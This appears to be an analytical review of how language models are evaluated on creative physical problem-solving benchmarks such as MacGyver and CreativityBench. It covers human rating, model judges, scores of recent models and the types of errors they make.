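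Tian and colleagues report that the rule gave them more accurate labels, but they don't describe how they checked. They also write that it applies to "generated" solutions, which might mean all the answers or only the models'. If it meant only the models', people's answers would have been marked more leniently.

It would be cleaner to collect ratings of feasibility and efficiency separately, so that doubts about efficiency couldn't affect the feasibility rating. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) does this with a model judge, instructing it to ignore efficiency when scoring feasibility.

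### How reviewers rated CreativityBench's stored answers

In the 100-task human review of CreativityBench's stored answers, Qian and colleagues collected several ratings besides the 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

| What the reviewers rated | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Conditions on the surroundings | 4.38 |
| Conditions on the thing acted on | 4.32 |
| Creativity | 3.92 |
| Physical grounding | 3.84 |
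| Feasibility of the action | 3.80 |
| Preparation of the part | 3.76 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.58 |

A mean feasibility rating of 3.80 is rather low for an answer key, since a stored answer that plainly works should get a 5. The mean could reflect mild doubts about most answers or serious doubts about some. For example, if 60% of the ratings were 5 and 40% were 2, the mean would also be 3.80. The paper gives only the means, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

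The low score for preparing the part is less surprising. Many unusual uses require breaking or dismantling something first, as with the lens from the reading glasses, and a reviewer may doubt that anyone would bother.

Qian and colleagues also report 63.0% agreement on persuasiveness. This isn't comparable to MacGyver's kappas, despite being similar in size, because it doesn't correct for chance. For example, if every rating had been a 3 or a 4 and the mean were 3.58, chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.24. A wider spread of ratings would mean less agreement by chance and a higher kappa.

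When the reviewers solved the tasks themselves, they picked the stored object and part only 14.6% of the time, so they were usually rating an answer that differed from their own. That could have lowered the scores they gave and partly offset the influence of the arguments they had read.

### Would the fixes work if someone tried them?

Everyone in these studies had to imagine the fix. Tian and colleagues point out that their human solvers had no visual or physical cues, and neither did the raters. Qian and colleagues note that their annotators read descriptions of objects instead of seeing or handling them.

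Raters can judge many fixes by imagining them. For example, they can reject GPT-4's suggestion of putting a shoebox inside a DVD case without trying it. Imagination is less reliable when the result depends on an amount, such as how much weight cold wax can hold or how hot a pizza gets through foil. Tian and colleagues give lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks as an example of GPT-4 misjudging what a tool can do. The plan is a poor one for most people, but someone with steady hands can lift a very fresh yolk without breaking it.

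No published study appears to have carried out the fixes proposed for MacGyver or CreativityBench, so nobody knows how often raters approve a fix that would fail or reject one that would work.

The closest evidence comes from experiments with robots. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) describes RoboTool, a system in which language models plan how to use nearby objects and write the code that controls the robot. A robotic arm used a hammer as a hook to pull a milk carton within reach, and a four-legged robot pushed a surfboard across the gap between two sofas to make a bridge. Across six such tasks, run ten times each, the success rate was 87% in simulation and 77% in the real world.

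The three tasks for the four-legged robot come closest to a comparison between imagined and real results, because the researchers scored its simulated runs by examining the generated code and by human evaluation. The simulated robot succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, and the real one in 24 of 30. This is weak evidence that people judging a plan are too optimistic, because the gap is only four runs and the real robot did better than the simulated one at lifting a heavy cube with a lever.

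The reasons for the failures also limit what we can learn from them about MacGyver. The researchers mainly blame errors in perception and movement, as when the robot fell down a soft sofa. A person might have carried out the same plan easily. Still, a written problem leaves out details like the softness of a sofa, and a rater wouldn't think to ask about them.

Pictures could show raters some of the details missing from the text. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CreativityBench, added generated images of each scene, object and part. A rater could then see whether a water jug is round enough to roll. But the images come from the same database as the text, so they will probably repeat the database's physical errors.

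A small physical trial would be fairly cheap, because Tian and colleagues have already published plenty of graded answers and many of the problems need only household objects. Researchers could leave out the dangerous answers, pick 50 that raters called feasible and 50 that they called infeasible, and have people who don't know the grades try each one several times. Ideally, the sample would include plenty of answers that split the raters, since the worse-label rule decides the score in those cases.

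## Can software or another model do the rating?

Paying three people to rate each answer is affordable for a few hundred answers but expensive when researchers test a dozen models on hundreds of problems each. The cheaper options are software that compares an answer with the reference solution and a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. The software hardly works on MacGyver. Model judges do better, but the evidence for them is weaker than their published accuracy suggests.

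### Counting shared words

BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation, counts the sequences of one to four words that an answer shares with a reference. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in context as a list of numbers and compares those lists, so it can give credit for a synonym. Tian and colleagues found that the correlation with human judgement on MacGyver was 0.07 for BLEU and 0.12 for BERTScore. Since 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, neither measure is much use here.

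Two short answers to the dough problem show what goes wrong. Suppose the reference solution is "Roll the wine bottle over the dough until it is even."

| Answer | Would it work? | Words shared | Two-word sequences shared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay the bottle on its side and use it like a rolling pin. | Yes | 3 of 13 | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| Roll the cotton towel over the dough until it is even. | No | 9 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 0.63 |

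In its basic form, BLEU multiplies the shares for one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences and takes the fourth root. For the towel, that is:

(9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9 × 4/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.63

The first answer gives the same fix as the reference in different words, and it scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. The second copies the reference almost exactly, except for the one object that determines whether the dough gets flat.

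BERTScore should detect that "rolling pin" is related to "roll". But the towel answer still matches the reference nearly everywhere, and a towel and a bottle are both ordinary kitchen objects. Adding more reference solutions would help with workable answers that use a different object, such as the water jug, but it wouldn't lower the towel's score.

### One judge and a five-point rubric

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used GPT-4o to score MacGyver answers with a single prompt. The prompt contains the problem and the answer, but no reference solution. The judge adds one point for each condition that the answer meets:

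1. It uses only the listed objects.
2. It shows a reasonable understanding of their properties and limits.
3. It respects physical constraints such as size, weight and strength.
4. It is practical and likely to solve the problem.
5. It is complete, logically ordered and clearly explained.

The judge explains its total in up to 100 words, then gives the number. A competent judge would give the wine bottle all five points and the towel only the first and perhaps the last, which is a much better ranking than BLEU's.

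Because the rubric adds up points, an answer with one impossible step can still earn three or four. Tian and colleagues' raters would give that answer a D and count it as wrong. The rubric also doesn't cover unsolvable problems. Someone who correctly explains that the takeaway food can't be heated safely hasn't proposed anything practical, so they probably couldn't earn the fourth point.

One published example includes an error that the judge flagged and another that it missed. A diver's goggles are fogging up, and the answer is to rub hand soap on the inside, although the problem states that the soap bottle is empty. The judge flagged this and gave the answer 1 point. Even that score was too high, because the answer also rinses the goggles under a tap, which isn't on the list, and the judge didn't mention it.

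In the other example, someone has to clean up a smashed vase, and the answer uses a dustpan with a broken handle to collect the smaller shards. The judge gave 4 points, on the grounds that the dustpan probably wouldn't work well. But only the handle is broken, and you can hold a dustpan by its edge, so the judge seems to have made the kind of mistake the benchmark is supposed to detect.

To validate the scores, Padmakumar and colleagues had two computer science PhD students grade 50 MacGyver answers with the same rubric. The students' scores correlated at 0.70 with each other, and the judge's correlated at 0.62 with their average. (The paper names both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the scorer in this check, so it isn't clear which one the figure describes.)

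These two correlations look closer than they are, because the average of two people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to match. We would expect a third student as consistent as the first two to have a correlation of about 0.76 with their average, so the judge is a usable but slightly worse substitute for a third student. Because the judge used the same rubric as the students, the check also can't show whether the rubric is good.

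### Three analysts and a shared set of notes

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* divides the work between three copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. They decide separately whether an answer is feasible, safe and effective. The process works as follows:

1. A problem analyst lists the constraints and the objects' properties, a solution analyst goes through the proposed steps, and a criterion analyst works out what the answer must do to count as, say, feasible.
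2. Software stores each point as a separate note, along with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The analysts answer each other's questions, give opinions and ask new questions. At each turn, the software retrieves the five most relevant notes, so the analyst doesn't have to reread the whole discussion.
4. Each analyst rates its certainty from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, the discussion ends, and otherwise there is a second round.
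5. The most certain analyst reads eight relevant notes and gives a yes or no.

The new system saves money by retrieving notes instead of giving every judge the full discussion at every turn, as ChatEval, an earlier system of this kind, does. ChatEval used about 75,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to evaluate one answer, while the new system used about 27,600, over 60% fewer. A single prompt would presumably cost far less than either.

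One worrying instruction requires an analyst to answer questions about missing details by making a reasonable assumption and presenting it as established or highly probable. If the solution analyst asks whether the water jug is round, the problem analyst might reply that it's a smooth cylinder, and this would go into the notes as a fact. The final verdict would then depend on a property that one of the judges had invented.

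To test the system, the researchers had five students judge whether 50 MacGyver answers written by three models were feasible, safe and effective. They took the majority verdict on each question as correct, which gave 150 verdicts. The majority found 52% of the answers feasible, 90% safe and 22% effective. For comparison, the first row of the table, which isn't in the paper, shows what you would score by calling every answer feasible, safe and ineffective without reading it.

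| Source of the verdicts | Share matching the majority |
|---|---|
| The same three verdicts for every answer | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o with a single prompt, four versions | 64.7% to 67.3% |
| ChatEval with GPT-4o | 76.7% |
| Three analysts with GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% |
| Three analysts with GPT-4o | 84.7% |
| The five students individually | 80.0% to 84.7% |

All four single-prompt judges did worse than the fixed verdicts, and ChatEval did only slightly better. The three analysts with GPT-4o beat the fixed verdicts by 17 verdicts out of 150, a real improvement but a smaller one than 84.7% suggests. The method depends heavily on the model, since the same procedure with GPT-4o-mini did worst of all.

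The judge matched the best student, although the comparison was slightly unfair to it. Each student's score was raised by having their own vote count toward the majority, while the judge had no vote. But the researchers chose the certainty threshold of 0.5 because it gave the best accuracy. If they tuned it on the same 50 answers, the 84.7% is a little too high.

A bigger problem is that the students hardly agreed. Their pairwise kappas averaged 0.23 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, while MacGyver's paid raters reached 0.67 to 0.77 on MacGyver's questions. Kappa tends to be lower when one verdict is very common, as "safe" was here, but that doesn't explain the whole gap.

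The instructions may have contributed. They told students to assume that a well-trained person would carry out the fix, but defined feasibility by what an average person could do. They also gave students rough percentages to expect, of 50% feasible, 80–90% safe and 30–40% effective. Students who were unsure of an answer could have used these to guess, which would bring the final percentages closer to the researchers' expectations.

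### Can software recognise an unconventional use?

A MacGyver answer can be feasible without being inventive, so researchers also want an automatic measure of unconventional use. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 573 unconventional solutions from MacGyver and had language models write conventional counterparts, each with its own problem. They then tested whether four existing types of creativity measure could distinguish the two sets.

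The Creativity Index searches large collections of web text for the solution's word sequences and gives a higher score when it finds fewer of them. Perplexity measures how improbable the words are according to a language model. It equals 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a perplexity of 14 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely words. The third type looks for repeated grammatical patterns, such as a determiner followed by a noun and a verb. The fourth is a model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which analyses and then scores the problem's difficulty and the solution's unconventionality and efficiency.

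| Measure | Sign of creativity | Unconventional set | Conventional set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | Higher | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity | Higher | 13.98 | 14.11 |
| Compressibility of the grammar | Lower | 6.158 | 6.152 |
| Solutions with a common grammatical pattern | Lower | 38.7% | 31.9% |
| Model judge, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.02 | 2.60 |

Only the model judge scored the unconventional set clearly higher. The differences in Creativity Index, perplexity and compressibility were tiny compared with the spread within each set, and they weren't all in the same direction. The share of solutions with a common grammatical pattern differed noticeably, but it was higher in the unconventional set. An inventive fix is often written as a plain list of instructions, so its grammar can be ordinary.

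This is partly because Lu and colleagues rephrased both sets to give them a similar style. That was sensible because they wanted to measure ideas, but it also removed most of what the text measures could have detected. On film plots, where they compared human writing with model writing, the Creativity Index separated the two groups easily (0.72 against 0.53).

They also tried a measure aimed at ideas. A model extracted five core concepts from each solution, and software calculated the average distance between their meanings. On 30 solutions of each kind, both averages were 0.402. This isn't very surprising either, since the concepts "bottle", "table" and "dough" are about equally related whether the bottle is rolling the dough or standing next to it.

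The judge's advantage is modest too. Scores varied by about one point within each set, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, a random unconventional solution would outscore a random conventional one about 62% of the time. This was the best result from several models and prompts.

The labels limit how well any judge could do. When graduate students compared random pairs from the study's datasets, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time. One solution labelled creative hides a dog's pill in bread and then shakes the bread in a lidded cup. Hiding a pill in food is conventional, and the shaking seems more likely to knock the pill out than to conceal it.

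The judge was also inconsistent. When Lu and colleagues changed "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. They also ran the judge three times on 20 cases. It gave the same verdict all three times in only 40% of cases, and the right verdict all three times in about 15%. If the verdicts were yes-or-no, guessing at random would give 25% and 12.5%.

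Twenty cases is a small sample, and newer models may be more consistent. The paper is also inconsistent about the judge's bias. The text describes a tendency to call solutions unconventional, but a figure caption describes the opposite. Still, anyone who uses a model judge should at least run it several times and reverse the question.

Asking a model to compare solutions seems to work better than asking it for a score. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation*, a model judge compared pairs of the 30 MacGyver solutions that annotators had ranked for inventiveness, and software used the comparisons to produce a ranking. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the average ranking by five people, whose own rankings correlated with each other at only 0.33 to 0.57. A correlation of 0.80 is a good result, even though averaging makes the target easier to match by removing much of the individual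 taste.

The same study has a separate measure, semantic entropy, for the range of ideas a model considers. At each step of a solution, the model writes ten possible continuations. Software groups those with the same meaning and adds up the probability P(Cᵢ) of each group Cᵢ:

H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

If all ten continuations mean the same thing, H is 0. With natural logarithms, ten equally likely meanings give the maximum of 2.30. On 50 MacGyver problems, people judged which of two models had the broader ideas. H matched their judgments with a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.34 to 0.49 for simpler measures of variety.

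If the scores use natural logarithms, though, the 14 models tested all averaged between 1.96 and 2.19, close to the maximum, which makes them hard to tell apart. The software that groups the continuations matched people's verdicts on only 78% of 55 test pairs. A wide range of ideas also isn't evidence that any of them work, because the correlation between range and judged feasibility was weakly negative for all four models checked.

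### Matching names instead of judging answers

CreativityBench avoids most of these problems because a program scores the chosen object and part by comparing names. A model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, judges only the description of how to use them.

Qian and colleagues first tried an ordinary model judge. In a pilot on 100 MacGyver problems, GPT-5.2 scored answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria: correctness, feasibility, physical grounding, coverage of the constraints, use of the available tools, and creativity. They separated the criteria because a solution can work without being creative, or be original but physically unworkable.

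Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas a judge's scores can vary. An answer's fluency or confident tone also can't affect the score. But the method still relies on a model's judgement, because GPT-5.2 chose the stored answers, and repeating the test won't reveal a bad choice.

### What 50 answers and some agreement can establish

Both validations of feasibility judges on MacGyver used 50 answers. That's enough to show that a judge does better than chance, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. The 95% interval for the rubric's correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.41 to 0.77, so the rubric could be anything from a fairly poor judge to one as good as a third student.

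The three analysts' 84.7% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if all 150 verdicts are independent. They aren't, because each answer received three verdicts, so the true margin is between 6 and 10 points. The test found no clear difference in reliability between the judge and a person, but this doesn't show that they are equally reliable.

The combined figure could also hide weak results on feasibility, the criterion that matters most here, because the paper doesn't break down accuracy by criterion. For example, a judge that matched the majority on 47 answers for safety, 44 for effectiveness and 36 for feasibility would have the same total of 127 out of 150, but only 72% accuracy on feasibility.

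The 50 answers also came from older models (Vicuna 33B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o), all released by 2024. Weaker models make fairly obvious mistakes, such as using an object that isn't there. A judge that catches those may miss a subtler error by a 2026 model, such as overestimating how much weight a bent coat hanger can hold.

GPT-4o also judged some of its own answers, and Lu and colleagues cite evidence that model judges prefer text written by models. If the three models contributed equally, each supplied only about 17 answers, far too few to detect a modest preference. When comparing models, it matters more that the judge is about equally accurate on all of them than that it is very accurate.

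A larger sample would solve the statistical problems, but it wouldn't show that the approved fixes work, because the raters might make the same mistakes as the judge. Both have learned about household repairs largely from other people. For example, putting a wet phone in a bag of rice is a popular fix that probably does little more than leaving it in the open air. The raters and the judge might both approve it, and their agreement would count as evidence that the judge is accurate.

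Two judges can agree with the raters equally often and still differ in accuracy. Suppose the raters are right about 85 fixes out of 100, and each judge agrees with them on 85. A judge that disagrees exactly where the raters are wrong is right about all 100. A judge that shares all the raters' mistakes is wrong about those 15 fixes and also about the 15 where it disagrees, so it is right about only 70.

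Agreement with raters shows that a judge can predict their ratings, which is useful if the aim is to save money on raters. It is weaker evidence of whether a fix would physically work. The *Automated Creativity Evaluation* paper acknowledges that its judge may reject unorthodox fixes because they depart from familiar patterns. Raters may well share this bias, which would be especially harmful here because the benchmark is meant to reward unorthodox fixes.

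Researchers often check a judge by looking at the cases where it disagrees with human raters. This misses any mistakes the judge and the raters share. A physical trial of improvised fixes should therefore include many answers that both confidently approved or both confidently rejected.

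## How well do the models of 2025 and 2026 score?

On CreativityBench, the average model picks the object stored as the correct answer in about half of the tasks, and the correct part of that object in about a fifth. Surprisingly, all five freely downloadable models, including some fairly small ones, beat GPT-5.2, although this result depends heavily on what counts as a right answer. On MacGyver, larger models generally do better, but the published rankings include no models from after early 2025.

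### Scores on CreativityBench

Qian and colleagues ran ten models on all 14,280 tasks. Five were closed models from OpenAI and Google. The other five were open models that anyone can download: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The prompt described every object. Each model could reason before answering, but its answer had to give the exact names of an object and a part. Most models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next word every time. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano don't offer that setting, so they ran with their usual randomness.

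| Model | Object score | Part score | Right part, once the object is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 39% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 41% |
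| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 21% |
| Average | 51.5% | 19.1% | 37% |

The last column is the part score divided by the object score.

The paper doesn't give a chance level, but we can estimate one. Suppose that scenes with 4, 7, 10 and 13 objects (the stored object plus 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractors) are equally common. Suppose also that every object has the database's average number of parts, which is 26,238 / 3,816 ≈ 6.9. A model that picked at random from the described objects would then score:

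- Object score: (1/4 + 1/7 + 1/10 + 1/13) / 4 ≈ 14%
- Part score: 14% / 6.9 ≈ 2%

The true chance level for parts is probably slightly higher, because objects with few parts are easier to guess, but all ten models still did far better than guessing. Even GPT-5 Nano's part score is nearly six times the chance level.

Qian and colleagues emphasise that scores fall by over 60% from objects to parts. Some fall is inevitable because the part score requires two right choices instead of one, and a random guesser's score would fall by about 85%. The last column of the table is more informative. The average scene has 8.5 objects and the average object has 6.9 parts, so the two choices have a similar number of options. The average model chose the right object 51% of the time and, when it did, chose the right part only 37% of the time, so choosing the part seems to be harder.

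For example, the stored answer for opening a sealed box might be the tip of a key, which is rigid and sharp enough to pierce the tape. One model might answer that the key's teeth could saw through the tape, and another that its wide, rounded handle could be pushed under the flap. Both would get the point for the object but not the point for the part, although the first method would probably work and the second probably wouldn't.

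A model that picks the right object but the wrong part has often misunderstood how the object would help. A model judge graded the feasibility of the instructions from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.59 when the part was right, 2.99 when the object was right but the part was wrong, and 3.08 when the object was wrong. This suggests that most of the lost points are not like the first plan, and that the gap does not mainly reflect where GPT-5.2 drew the boundaries between parts.

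GPT-5 Nano, an extreme case, picked the stored object more often than GPT-5.2. But when it picked the right object, it identified the right part only 21% of the time, not much better than the 15% expected from guessing.

### Why does GPT-5.2 score below Qwen3?

Qwen3-32B matched the benchmark's stored answers about 1.4 times as often as GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 wrote the benchmark. GPT-5.2 did better when the judge graded the instructions, averaging 3.87 out of 5 for correctness on answers with the right part, compared with 2.65 for Qwen3-32B. The gap was largest for conditions that the target object must meet, such as being soft enough to cut, where GPT-5.2 averaged 4.15 and Qwen3-32B averaged 2.33.

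Qian and colleagues conclude that discovering an unusual use and reasoning carefully about it are different abilities, and that Qwen3 is better at the first and GPT-5.2 at the second. They may be right, but the grades cover only the answers in which a model had already found the right part, about 2,600 tasks for GPT-5.2 and 3,700 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's extra tasks may have been harder to explain.

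That alone probably doesn't account for the gap. Suppose Qwen3-32B solved every task that GPT-5.2 solved, plus 1,100 more, and the judge gave all the extra ones the lowest grade. Its average on the shared tasks would still be only 3.34.

A fairer comparison would use all the tasks. We can give a model no credit when it names the wrong part, and otherwise scale its credit linearly from 0% for a correctness grade of 1 to 100% for a grade of 5. The second column of the next table shows the results of this calculation, which isn't in the paper.

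| Model | Credit over all tasks | Feasibility with the right part | Feasibility with the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.0% | 4.39 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 12.1% | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.8% | 3.41 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.6% | 3.23 | 2.69 |

GPT-5.2 scores highest on this measure, and the two larger Qwen3 models score below GPT-5 Mini. The OpenAI models may have had an advantage, because the judge compared each set of instructions with a stored solution that GPT-5.2 had written, and models from the same company may tend to mention the same conditions.

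The feasibility grades are more revealing because the judge was instructed to assess the action itself, without comparing it to the stored solution. It rated GPT-5.2's fixes almost as feasible when the model picked the wrong object as when it picked the right part. With the wrong object, GPT-5 Mini's fixes scored slightly higher and Qwen3's scored clearly lower.

This suggests that many of GPT-5.2's "wrong" answers are reasonable alternatives. The judge graded feasibility as 0, 1 or 2, and Qian and colleagues rescaled the grades to run from 1 to 5. An average of 4.30 on the new scale is 1.65 on the old one, so at least 65% of these answers must have received full marks. When GPT-5.2's other answers are included, the same method shows that at least about 56% of its answers across the whole benchmark received full marks, compared with at most about 47% of Qwen3-32B's. So if the judge's grades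 are right, GPT-5.2 proposes feasible actions more often than Qwen3-32B, despite its lower part score.

Caution is needed with these figures because the judge graded only a 10% sample of the failures, and because a feasible action doesn't always solve the problem. For example, pressing a cushion against a parcel is easy but doesn't open it. Still, the figures weaken the case for comparing models using a single stored answer, because the OpenAI models seem to lose more points than the others on workable alternatives.

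The scores could also depend on how much built-in reasoning each model was allowed, which Qian and colleagues don't report. They could set GPT-5.2's temperature but not GPT-5 Mini's, which may mean that GPT-5.2 ran with its built-in reasoning turned off. They warn that differences between model families can depend on prompting and implementation, and say their main conclusions don't rely on the exact order. That caution is sensible, but in their introduction they present GPT-5's loss to Qwen3-32B as a clear sign that better reasoning doesn't always bring more creativity.

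### Do the gains level off with size?

Qian and colleagues also claim that gains from larger models quickly level off. Besides the full test, they ran eight of the models on a 10% sample of the tasks, which gives a rough check on the figures.

| Model | Part score, all tasks | Part score, 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.9% | 24.9% |
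| GPT-5 Nano | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 14.2% |

In both families and both columns, the second step up in model size brings a smaller gain than the first. The second step is also a smaller increase in size (2.3 times, from 14B to 32B, compared with 3.5 times, from 4B to 14B), but the pattern remains after adjusting for this. On the full set, Qwen3 gained about 3.3 percentage points per doubling in size in the first step and 0.9 in the second.

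The two Gemini models add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly higher part score than Flash, but a slightly lower object score.

The GPT figures are weaker evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, and GPT-5.2 is a later version than the other two, so any difference could come from changes in training. Their object scores fall from 57.2% for Nano to 48.6% for Mini, then rise to 52.1% for GPT-5.2, rather than levelling off.

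The precision of the scores is also unclear. If all 14,280 tasks were independent, each score would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. But the tasks may share as few as 595 stored answers. In the worst case, where a model either succeeds on every version of an answer or fails on every version, the margin would be about 3.5 points. Qwen3-32B's 1.1-point lead over Qwen3-14B could then easily be noise, or the real lead could be several points larger.

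The 10% sample gives some reason to worry about this. All eight models finished in the same order as on the full set, which is reassuring, but GPT-5.2 scored 4 points lower, twice the margin we would expect from about 1,400 independent tasks.

Three sizes are too few to show where a curve flattens, because one unusually good or bad model can create or hide the bend. Qwen3 comes in several sizes that the researchers didn't test, from 0.6B to 235B. Running all of them would give a proper curve and take fairly little compute.

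Even a clear plateau in part scores might not mean that the models had stopped improving, because the score measures agreement with GPT-5.2's choice of the best part, and some of those choices are debatable. If a sensible person would agree with 40% of them, a perfect model might score around 40%, and scores would level off as models approached that limit. We don't know the real ceiling. The claim that gains shrink is reasonable for Qwen3's part scores between 4B and 32B, but three data points per family are far too few to support the broader claim that creative tool use doesn't scale with size.

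### Newer models on MacGyver problems

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* has the widest recent comparison on MacGyver. It covers 300 of the problems and 13 models, one of which, Qwen3-32B, was tested with reasoning both on and off. The models wrote their solutions one step at a time, and the software kept the most probable continuation at each step. The three-analyst judge then decided whether the finished solution was feasible, safe and effective, and the total is the average of those three scores. Here are nine of the 14 results.

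| Model | Feasible | Safe | Effective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 21% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 65% | 78% | 12% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66% | 75% | 12% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 76% | 12% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B Distilled | 58% | 75% | 7% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 49% | 74% | 8% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 68% | 4% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 53% | 2% | 27% |
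| Vicuna 7B | 20% | 45% | 0% | 22% |

Only Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model came out in 2025, and the rest are mainly of historical interest.

The best-supported finding here is that reasoning raises feasibility scores. Turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's score by 16 points, a difference too large to attribute to chance on 300 problems. DeepSeek R1 70B Distilled, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of a reasoning model, scored 13 points higher than the original.

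Size also seems to help, with no sign of levelling off in the Llama family. The total rose by 12 points from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B, and by another 12 from there to Llama 3.1 405B, though the second step was a smaller relative increase in size. This comparison is rough because the models aren't all the same version of Llama. Padmakumar and colleagues found a similar trend among older, smaller models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of MacGyver answers was 0.28 for OLMo-1B and 0.46 for OLMo-7B. Training the larger model to follow instructions raised its average to 0.62, almost as big a gain as the increase in size.

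The evidence that newer models do better is more mixed. GPT-4o easily beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 42% in total, but it's a different kind of model. The Llama models with 70B parameters show no clear trend, with totals of 36% for version 3, 33% for a variant of version 3.1 and 39% for version 3.3. GPT-4o, from 2024, also beat every 2025 model in the comparison.

GPT-4o's first place is somewhat suspect because the judge is also built on GPT-4o. The scores are also probably too low overall. Students rated answers from three of the models to validate the judge. For those models, the judge's averages on the 300 problems were 44% for feasibility, 64% for safety and 8% for effectiveness, compared with 52%, 90% and 22% from the students' majority. The two sets of answers weren't identical, but the judge seems to be much stricter than people about safety and effectiveness.

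### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

CreativityBench accepts only the stored solution, so a stronger model can lose points there for an original answer that could earn credit on MacGyver, which accepts any solution that works.

The two benchmarks also set different tasks. MacGyver requires a model to supply most of the physics from memory and then write several steps that fit together. The main difficulty in CreativityBench is comparing candidates in a long text, and knowing more about the world may help less with that. The CreativityBench measure most similar to MacGyver's is the feasibility grade, and the OpenAI models do lead on it.

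The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the two rankings have few models in common. Both include Qwen3-32B and apparently Llama 3.3 70B, which is the name given for the Llama model in an appendix to the CreativityBench paper. Qwen3-32B beats Llama on both benchmarks with less than half as many parameters. No OpenAI or Google model appears in both, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.2 would beat Qwen3-32B on MacGyver.

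### Which models are still untested?

None of CreativityBench's ten models is from Anthropic or was released in 2026. Researchers still use MacGyver's problems, but with their own instructions and grading. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a broader test of creativity, uses them for its problem-solving task and asks for solutions with as few steps as possible, ideally in under 100 words. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has a judge grade answers from 1 to 10 on unconventional thinking, practical feasibility and use of the available items.

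The second scheme describes grades of 1 to 3 as "hallucinatory/boring", so a low grade could mean that a fix is either impossible or dull. Scores from these studies can't simply be added to the table above, even where the problems are the same.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all released in September 2026, don't seem to have published scores on either benchmark. Their part scores may differ from GPT-5.2's 18%, and a low part score wouldn't show that they can't improvise. A new run on CreativityBench should have a judge grade the feasibility of every answer, including those that don't match the stored one, because a better model may sometimes find a better object than GPT-5.2 did.

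## Why do models propose fixes that cannot work?

Models often propose impossible fixes because they misjudge what an object can do. They also use objects that aren't there, ignore conditions stated in the problem, or achieve something other than the goal. The only hand-sorted figures for how often each mistake occurs on MacGyver are for GPT-4 in 2023. They are out of date, but newer models make many of the same mistakes.

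Tian and colleagues had people grade GPT-4's answers to all 1,683 MacGyver problems. On the 1,306 solvable ones, 18.9% of its answers were efficient, 42.5% were feasible but inefficient, and 37.5% were infeasible. In the remaining 1.1%, GPT-4 wrongly called the problem unsolvable. The infeasible share may be a little too high, because the researchers sometimes used the lowest of the three raters' grades instead of the majority grade, and may have done so here.

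### What was wrong with 200 of GPT-4's answers

The researchers then went through 200 of the infeasible answers by hand and sorted the errors into five types.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool use | 42.4% | Staple duct tape on top of broken glasses |
| Goal not achieved | 17.7% | Cut up a comforter (a thick quilt) to save space when packing |
| Unavailable tools | 16.9% | Use a pulley when the list has only a rope, a plank and a brick |
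| Wrong spatial understanding | 10.8% | Put a shoebox inside an empty DVD case |
| Constraints ignored | 9.5% | Rub soap on foggy goggles when the soap bottle is empty |

Only the stapler, comforter and shoebox are GPT-4's errors. The pulley is a made-up example from the instructions that Qian and colleagues gave a model judge, and the soap comes from the goggles answer in Padmakumar and colleagues' study.

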